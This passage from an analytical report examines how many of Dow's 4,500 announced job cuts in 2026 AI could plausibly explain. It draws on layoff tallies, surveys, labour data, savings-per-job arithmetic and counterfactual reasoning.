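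The table combines Challenger, Gray & Christmas' figures for January with later ones. The January figures are from the firm's *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). The totals for October, November and the year so far are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the matching AI figures are from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The May figures are from the exchange operator CME Group.

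| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share rose partly because the total fell. The 2025 total included almost 294,000 cuts that the firm attributed directly to DOGE, the federal government's cost-cutting drive. Without them, AI's share that year would have been about 6%, so most of the rise to 21% came from employers citing AI more often.

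The monthly figures vary a lot because a few large announcements can dominate them. Amazon, UPS and Dow accounted for almost half of all the cuts in January, according to Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009*. Employers attributed 101,743 cuts to AI in the first half of the year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026). They attributed only about 20,000 to it from July to October, and then more than that in November alone. November's figure was 16 times October's, but AI's ability to replace workers did not grow that much in a month.

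Employers outside technology accounted for much of November's increase. Challenger said that insurers and consumer-products makers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, planned to use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Dow had linked a large programme of cuts to AI and automation ten months earlier, when fewer manufacturers were doing so.

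The count shows how often employers cite AI and in which industries, but not how many jobs AI has replaced. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that it records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the causes. The AI total therefore includes any cuts falsely blamed on AI and omits any in which the company kept quiet about AI's role. Announced cuts may also include vacant positions, and some never happen, according to CME Group.

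### Under which reason did Dow's cut fall?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not publish which reason it counted Dow's cut under. It wrote that chemical manufacturers had announced 4,701 cuts in January, mostly at Dow, which "cited a shift to implementing artificial intelligence and automation". If the firm put all 4,500 Dow jobs under one reason, its January totals for each reason rule out some of the possibilities.

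| Reason | Cuts in January | Could Dow's 4,500 be among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | No, because UPS accounts for about 30,000 |
| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | Yes |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | Only if Amazon's 16,000 are elsewhere |
| Closing | 12,738 | Unlikely, because Dow named no closures |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | Yes |
| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | No |

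The firm also has a category called "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which would fit Dow's phrase about AI and automation, but it recorded no cuts under that category in January. Each of the other listed reasons accounts for too few cuts to include Dow's.

The firm most likely counted Dow's cuts under AI, given how it described the announcement. If so, Dow alone made up about 59% of the month's AI total, even though it had never said how many of the 4,500 jobs had anything to do with AI. The category doesn't separate cuts made partly because of AI from those made entirely because of it, so a company that expects AI to replace 50 people in a cut of 4,500 can add as much to the total as one that expects it to replace all of them.

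The firm also seems to have included Dow's cuts outside the United States. The 4,500 is a worldwide figure, and only about half of Dow's employees work in the United States and Canada. If the firm had counted only about half of the 4,500, other chemical makers would have accounted for most of the 4,701 cuts, but the firm said most were Dow's.

CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* said that Dow and Pinterest attributed their cuts in part to AI, and gave the firm's total for AI-related job cuts. If that total includes Dow's cuts, the Dow example and the total draw on the same announcement, so they are not separate pieces of evidence that AI was eliminating jobs.

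### What do executives say in surveys?

In February 2026 the US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Almost 90% said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years, according to Rogelberg. The survey is better evidence than companies' announcements because executives have less reason to impress investors in a research survey than in a press release. But about one company in ten could still have seen an effect, and Dow could be one of them.

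Executives expect AI to affect jobs more in future. About 40% of employers in the World Economic Forum's 2025 *Future of Jobs Report* expected to reduce staff because of it. An S&P Global business survey pointed to only a marginal net decline in employment from AI over the following year. S&P Global concluded that companies could not attribute their recent headcount reductions to AI alone, and that other factors were often at least as important.

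The survey of past effects and the forecasts can both be right, because many managers think AI will soon do work that it does not do yet. They may cut jobs early for that reason. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told the New York Times that companies say they are "anticipating" AI that will take over jobs, but "it hasn't happened yet". Early cuts could make sense for Dow, whose programme runs to the end of 2028. They would also make AI's contribution harder to check, since AI may take over the work long after the employees have left.

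### Is AI already displacing workers?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, argues that AI is already affecting employment. A study he published in 2025 found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs AI could affect most. Employment of most experienced workers held steady or grew. In February 2026 he also pointed to a 2.7% rise in US productivity in 2025, and to revised figures showing only 181,000 new jobs despite fast economic growth. AI could explain some of that, but productivity rises for many other reasons.

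The Yale Budget Lab looked for a broader effect in the US government's monthly household survey. It measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, because mass replacement of clerks or programmers would shrink those groups compared with others. It also measured how long people from jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. It found no significant change in either measure between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and March 2026.

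These findings are compatible, because an employer who stops hiring graduates reduces employment among the young without laying anyone off, and the effect on the whole workforce may be too small to notice. One American education business told S&P Global that many companies now use AI where they would once have recruited a young person. At Dow, this would show up as unfilled vacancies. But Dow budgeted for severance, so it was mostly cutting existing employees, and Brynjolfsson's result is only indirect evidence about them.

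Economists have cited stable national figures as a reason to doubt the AI explanation. Elena Magrini of Lightcast, a labour market analytics firm, told *Human Resources Director* in October that AI was not replacing workers en masse, saying "we are not seeing that in the labor data". This is good evidence against claims that AI is causing mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that employers are misusing AI as an excuse. Even if AI really caused all 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to it from January to November, they would amount to less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States.

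More recent figures are also inconclusive. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Yale data end before AI-related announcements peaked in May, and AI has improved since then. National statistics also cannot show why a single company cut 4,500 jobs.

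### Would a disclosure rule have helped?

New York State requires employers to disclose whether automation played a part in a layoff. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned website, mentions this rule in its account of AI-washing. The rule could have applied to Dow only if the company laid off people in New York. Dow's head office is in Michigan, and the employees known to have received notices in June worked in Michigan and Texas.

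A similar rule in those states would have forced Dow to say more than it did, but perhaps not much more. Dow could truthfully answer yes if ordinary software had replaced a few clerks, and a yes would not show whether automation had replaced 20 jobs or 2,000. To learn more, a regulator would have to ask for an estimate, for each type of job, of how many cuts were due to AI and how many to other automation.

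### Why did the shares fall?

Dow's shares fell 2% before the market opened on 29 January, according to Michigan Public's *Dow to cut about 4,500 jobs*. Reuters reported that they were down 5.8% later that morning. If Dow hoped that mentioning AI would lift its share price, that did not happen that morning.

However, investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once. Dow forecast first-quarter sales of $9.4 billion, about 9% below the $10.33 billion that analysts expected. Its adjusted fourth-quarter loss was 34 cents a share, smaller than the 46 cents analysts expected. Investors also learned that the programme would cost up to $1.5 billion. The weak forecast alone could explain the fall, and the shares might have dropped further without the promised savings.

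The fall is also weak evidence of Dow's motive, which depends on what its managers expected before the announcement. A company can choose its words to please investors and still fail. A comparison of many similar companies, some that mentioned AI when announcing layoffs and some that didn't, could show whether investors usually reward companies for mentioning it.

### Four tests for Dow

Dow did not name AI as the cause of the cuts, which is the best defence against the charge that it falsely blamed AI. But the way Dow presented the news had much the same effect on readers as blaming AI would have, whether or not it intended this.

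Dow had enough reason to make a large round of cuts even without AI, because it had lost $2.4 billion in a year and needed to save money. By contrast, Block, a payments company that cut nearly half its workforce in 2026 and said it would use AI to automate more work, said its business was accelerating at the time. Weak sales are therefore a less convincing explanation for Block's cuts, although over-hiring is still possible. Dow's losses make AI-washing possible, but they are weak evidence of it because most companies that cut jobs have some financial reason.

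**Did Dow show AI doing the work?** Dow showed AI doing only a few tasks. It had working tools for legal research and freight invoices, which is more than Forrester found at many companies, but it described no system that could take over the work of thousands of employees. Dow does poorly on this test, though its managers may honestly have expected the technology to catch up.

Dow refused to say how many of its job cuts were due to AI. Hewlett-Packard, by comparison, linked as many as 6,000 job cuts over several years to its AI plans, a figure that people can later check against what the company's software does. Dow may have refused because it wanted credit for AI without having to prove anything, because it didn't want to tell employees how many of them it was replacing with software, or because it didn't know.

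Dow is therefore an equally poor example of AI-washing in Altman's sense and of AI taking 4,500 jobs. The fairest criticism is that Dow let investors and journalists connect AI with the cuts, then withheld the information they needed to judge the connection.

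## How many of the 4,500 jobs could AI explain?

AI could explain anywhere from almost none of the 4,500 job cuts to about 1,800, or 40%. The range is wide partly because Dow has published little about the cuts, and partly because saying that AI explains a job loss can mean three different things. The calculations below are illustrations based on assumptions that could easily be wrong, so they are useful mainly for ruling out extreme claims.

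### Three meanings of "explain"

Someone who says that AI explains a job cut could mean any of these:

- AI already does the work when Dow cuts the job.
- Dow cuts the job in the expectation that AI will do the work later.
- Dow would have kept the job if it had no AI and expected none.

The last of these is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the cause. Nobody can observe this directly, but it is what most people want to know when they ask whether someone lost a job because of AI. The invented cases below show how a job can count under one meaning but not another.

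| Invented case | Does AI already do the work? | Does Dow expect AI to do it later? | Would the job have survived without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool takes over invoice checking, and Dow cuts the clerk who did it | Yes | No need | Yes |
| The same tool takes over, but Dow was already closing the clerk's office to save money | Yes | No need | No |
| Dow cuts a planner only because it expects to have an AI agent in 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
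| Dow cuts a planner to meet a savings target, and expects AI to help the remaining staff | No | Yes | No |
| Dow cuts a manager whose approval nobody needs | No | No | No |

A visitor who saw software checking invoices in the clerk's old office might blame the software for the clerk's job loss, even if Dow had been closing the office anyway. The visitor could also overlook AI's part in the planner's job loss. If the agent never works, AI will have done none of the planner's tasks, but the planner would still have a job if Dow had not expected the agent to work.

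The estimates here are about the total number of cuts, which AI may not have changed even if it affected who lost their job. Dow may have settled on roughly 4,500 cuts because it needed to save a certain amount, and only then chosen the positions. Without AI, a clerk who was cut might have stayed, and a salesperson might have been cut instead.

### What does Dow save per job?

In July Carter expected the job cuts made so far to add more than $200 million to operating EBITDA in the second half of 2026, according to the transcript from Benzinga. Dow had made about 55% of the 4,500 cuts, or about 2,475. If these save exactly $200 million in six months, that is about $81,000 per job, or $162,000 a year. At the same rate, all 4,500 cuts would save about $730 million a year, which is 55% of the $1.33 billion that Dow expects from productivity improvements.

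The true saving per role is probably higher. Carter gave $200 million as a minimum, and Dow saves nothing on an employee who is still working out a notice period. If Dow stopped paying for the average role one month into the half-year, it would save about $194,000 per role a year. Dow spent an average of about $160,000 per employee on wages and benefits in 2025, so the people who lost their jobs were probably paid at least as well as the average employee. This would be consistent with Dow removing layers of management, but also with it cutting engineers or lawyers.

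Dow budgeted $133,000 to $178,000 of severance per role. If each role cut saves $162,000 a year, Dow would recover the severance in 10 to 13 months. Dow's *Form 8-K* (2026) also lists $70 million to $90 million for carrying out the workforce reduction, which would extend the period to between 11 and 15 months.

The severance per job is similar to that in an earlier round of cuts, when Dow did not mention AI. In the first quarter of 2025, Dow booked $207 million in severance for about 1,500 roles, or $138,000 each.

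Job cuts pay for themselves quickly without AI wherever Dow can drop the work. If nobody reads a monthly report, Dow can stop producing it and save the pay of the person who wrote it. AI is relevant only when the work has to continue, and even then Dow could move the work elsewhere instead.

Dow could also have afforded a lot of software. It announced in January that the whole programme would have one-time costs of up to $1.5 billion. Even if Dow spent all of that on replacing these 4,500 roles, it would recover the money in about two years, excluding the cost of running the software. The savings are therefore consistent with AI replacing anywhere from none to all of the people who left. The actual number depends on how much of their work Dow could stop doing, which it has not disclosed.

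If Dow could recover the severance in about a year, it could presumably have made the same cuts in 2023 or 2024, so the savings alone don't easily explain why it waited until 2026. Managers may have put off painful layoffs until heavy losses forced them to act, as is common, in which case the downturn is the better explanation. Alternatively, Dow may have needed these employees until better software made their work easier to automate, in which case AI may have played a part.

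### What if Dow had cut as much as Evonik?

Evonik, a German chemical maker that faced the same downturn, planned to cut about 10% of its jobs by 2029, according to Digital Journal. If AI played no part in Evonik's plan, and the downturn would have led Dow to cut the same 10%, then the downturn would explain 3,460 of Dow's 4,500 job cuts. That would leave 1,040, or 23%, for AI and every other cause.

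This remainder changes a lot with small changes in the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cuts in 2026 programme due to downturn | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Downturn explains a cut of 10% | 3,460 | 1,040 |
| Downturn explains 3% a year for two years, close to Evonik's pace | 2,080 | 2,420 |
| Downturn explains 10% since the start of 2025, including the 1,500 cuts Dow announced that January | 2,100 | 2,400 |
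| The same, including all 2,300 cuts Dow announced in 2025 | 1,300 | 3,200 |

The two-year period in the table matches Dow's plans, because Dow expects the programme to be substantially complete by the end of 2027. A company that has to save money now may cut jobs quickly rather than over several years, so the pace alone does not show that Dow had another reason.

Dow had already announced 2,300 job cuts in 2025 in response to the downturn. It had about 36,000 employees at the start of that year. If the downturn explains cutting 10% of them, or 3,600 jobs, across both years, it explains only 1,300 of the 4,500 cuts announced in 2026. That leaves 3,200 cuts that the downturn doesn't explain, three times as many as when the 2025 cuts are left out.

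One could argue for leaving out 800 of the 2,300 cuts, because Dow announced them with the closure of three European plants. By the end of June 2026 Dow had nearly finished the other 1,500, but it expected to pay severance related to the closures until early 2030. A fair comparison would also have to include any cuts Evonik made before its June announcement, which would bring the remainder back down.

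The result depends mostly on the assumption that the downturn explains a 10% cut, and evidence from one rival is not enough to establish that figure. Each percentage point equals 346 jobs at Dow, so if the figure were 13%, the downturn would account for virtually all 4,500 cuts.

AI's share could be smaller or larger than the remainder. It could be smaller because the remainder also reflects every other reason Dow had to cut more than Evonik, and larger because some of the 3,460 cuts could be due to AI.

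### How much of the work could AI save?

A different approach is to start with Dow's office work and assume that AI saves part of it. In the latest figures on Dow's US staff, 8,971 of 17,439 employees (51%) were managers, professionals, salespeople or administrative workers. If the share is the same in other countries, Dow had about 17,800 such employees worldwide at the end of 2025.

The table shows how many full-time jobs the time saved by AI would equal, and how many jobs Dow would cut if it turned only some of that time into job cuts.

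| Share of office labour AI saves | Equivalent in jobs | Cuts if Dow uses half of the saving | Cuts if Dow uses a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 890 | 450 | 220 |
| 10% | 1,780 | 890 | 450 |
| 20% | 3,560 | 1,780 | 890 |

Counting half of the workforce as office workers instead of 51% would give 865, 1,730 and 3,460 jobs, which is almost the same. Research, selling and administration could account for at most 38% of Dow's wages, and applying that share to the workforce would lower every result by about a quarter. Some technicians spend their day on laboratory records and data, and counting technicians as office workers would raise every result by almost half. The share of labour that AI saves matters most, because raising it from 5% to 20% quadruples the result.

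The trials of office AI tools found that they saved about 3% to 6% of working time. If every office employee at Dow used the tools and saved as much time as the people in the trials, that would equal the work of roughly 530 to 1,070 people. The 10% and 20% figures are assumptions about newer agents. Agents have improved quickly since the trials, so a 20% saving by the end of 2027 is quite possible, but Dow has not reported a saving close to that.

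The calculation leaves out the plants. In Dow's January results release, Fitterling said the programme aimed for "step-change productivity across every business and function", so some cuts may have come from plants or laboratories, where AI could also have played a part.

The assumption about how much saved time becomes job cuts is harder to check. Dow probably turns more of the saved time into cuts than most companies would, because it is reorganising whole departments, but it is unlikely to turn all of it into cuts.

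### Why not take an average?

The three calculations measure different things, so it would not make sense to average them and call the answer "somewhere around 1,500". The savings per job show whether a cut pays, but not how many jobs were lost to AI. The comparison with Evonik gives the number of cuts left over after one assumption about the downturn. The office calculation gives the amount of work AI could do, whether or not Dow cut a job as a result.

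The calculations are more useful as checks on each other. Suppose the downturn leaves 3,200 cuts unexplained, but AI can save only 5% of office labour. AI could then have taken over the work of about 890 people, and the other 2,300 or so cuts would need a different explanation. A large number of cuts that the downturn doesn't explain is therefore not enough to show that AI had a large effect.

### AI and the downturn can work together

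Dow looked for savings because it was losing money, and AI may have made some of those savings possible. The same job cut could therefore have both causes, so it makes no sense to divide the cuts between AI and the downturn, and the shares of different causes need not add up to 100%.

In a hypothetical department of 100 people, the company cuts no jobs in a normal year without AI. With AI but no downturn, it cuts one job, because managers use most of the saved time for other work. With a downturn but no AI, it cuts 10. With both, it cuts 13, because managers who have to save money use AI to get the work done with fewer people.

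Without AI, there would have been 10 cuts instead of 13, so AI accounts for three of them, or 23%. Without the downturn, there would have been one cut, so the downturn accounts for 12, or 92%. Both percentages are correct, but they add up to 115% because some of the jobs would have survived if either cause had been absent, so they are counted under both.

The total can also be less than 100%. A clerk may lose a job after AI takes over invoice checking and orders fall at the same time. If either event alone would have led the company to cut the job, the clerk would have lost it even without the other. Under the counterfactual meaning, neither event then explains the cut.

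The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to make the shares add up. It averages the effect a cause has when it comes first and when it comes after the others. In the department, AI leads to one cut if it comes first and three if it comes after the downturn, for an average of two. The downturn leads to 10 cuts if it comes first and 12 if it comes after AI, for an average of 11, which brings the total to 13. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it is a convention, and it does not identify two people who would have kept their jobs without AI.

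AI could therefore have increased the number of job cuts by several hundred, even if Dow would never have announced the programme in a profitable year. Strong evidence that the downturn led to the cuts is not strong evidence that AI didn't contribute.

### What range is defensible under each meaning?

The ranges below are judgments about what the evidence allows, and Dow could narrow them considerably by publishing what it knows.

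| Meaning | Defensible range | Share of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI already did the work when Dow cut the job | About 50 to 900 | 1% to 20% |
| AI already did the work, or Dow expected it to later | About 200 to 1,800 | 4% to 40% |
| The job would have survived without AI | Almost none to about 1,800 | 0% to 40% |

The low estimate for work that AI already did covers the few tools Dow has described, such as one that checks freight invoices and probably saves the work of fewer than ten people. The high estimate assumes that AI saved 5% of all office labour and that Dow turned the whole saving into job cuts. Both assumptions are generous for a company that had given Microsoft's assistant to about a fifth of its workforce by late 2024, so the true number is more likely in the lower half of the range.

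Including the jobs that Dow cut in expectation of AI widens the range. Fitterling told analysts in January that Dow would use AI to remove steps from its work, so expectations probably played some part. The lower figure of 200 assumes a saving of 5%, a quarter of which becomes job cuts, while the upper figure of 3,560 assumes a saving of 20%, half of which becomes job cuts. The upper figure would leave fewer than 1,000 cuts for everything else, including the management layers and bureaucracy that Carter emphasised when explaining the programme.

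If AI agents turn out to be better in 2027 than Dow's managers expected, that can explain only cuts Dow had not yet decided on.

The number of jobs that would have survived without AI is the hardest to estimate. It is unlikely to exceed 1,800, because Dow had little reason to cut a job because of AI unless AI did the work or Dow expected it to. Dow could also have cut jobs to pay for AI, but it has not announced enough spending to make that likely. The number could be close to zero, since the cuts save money even without AI and Dow might have cut 4,500 jobs anyway.
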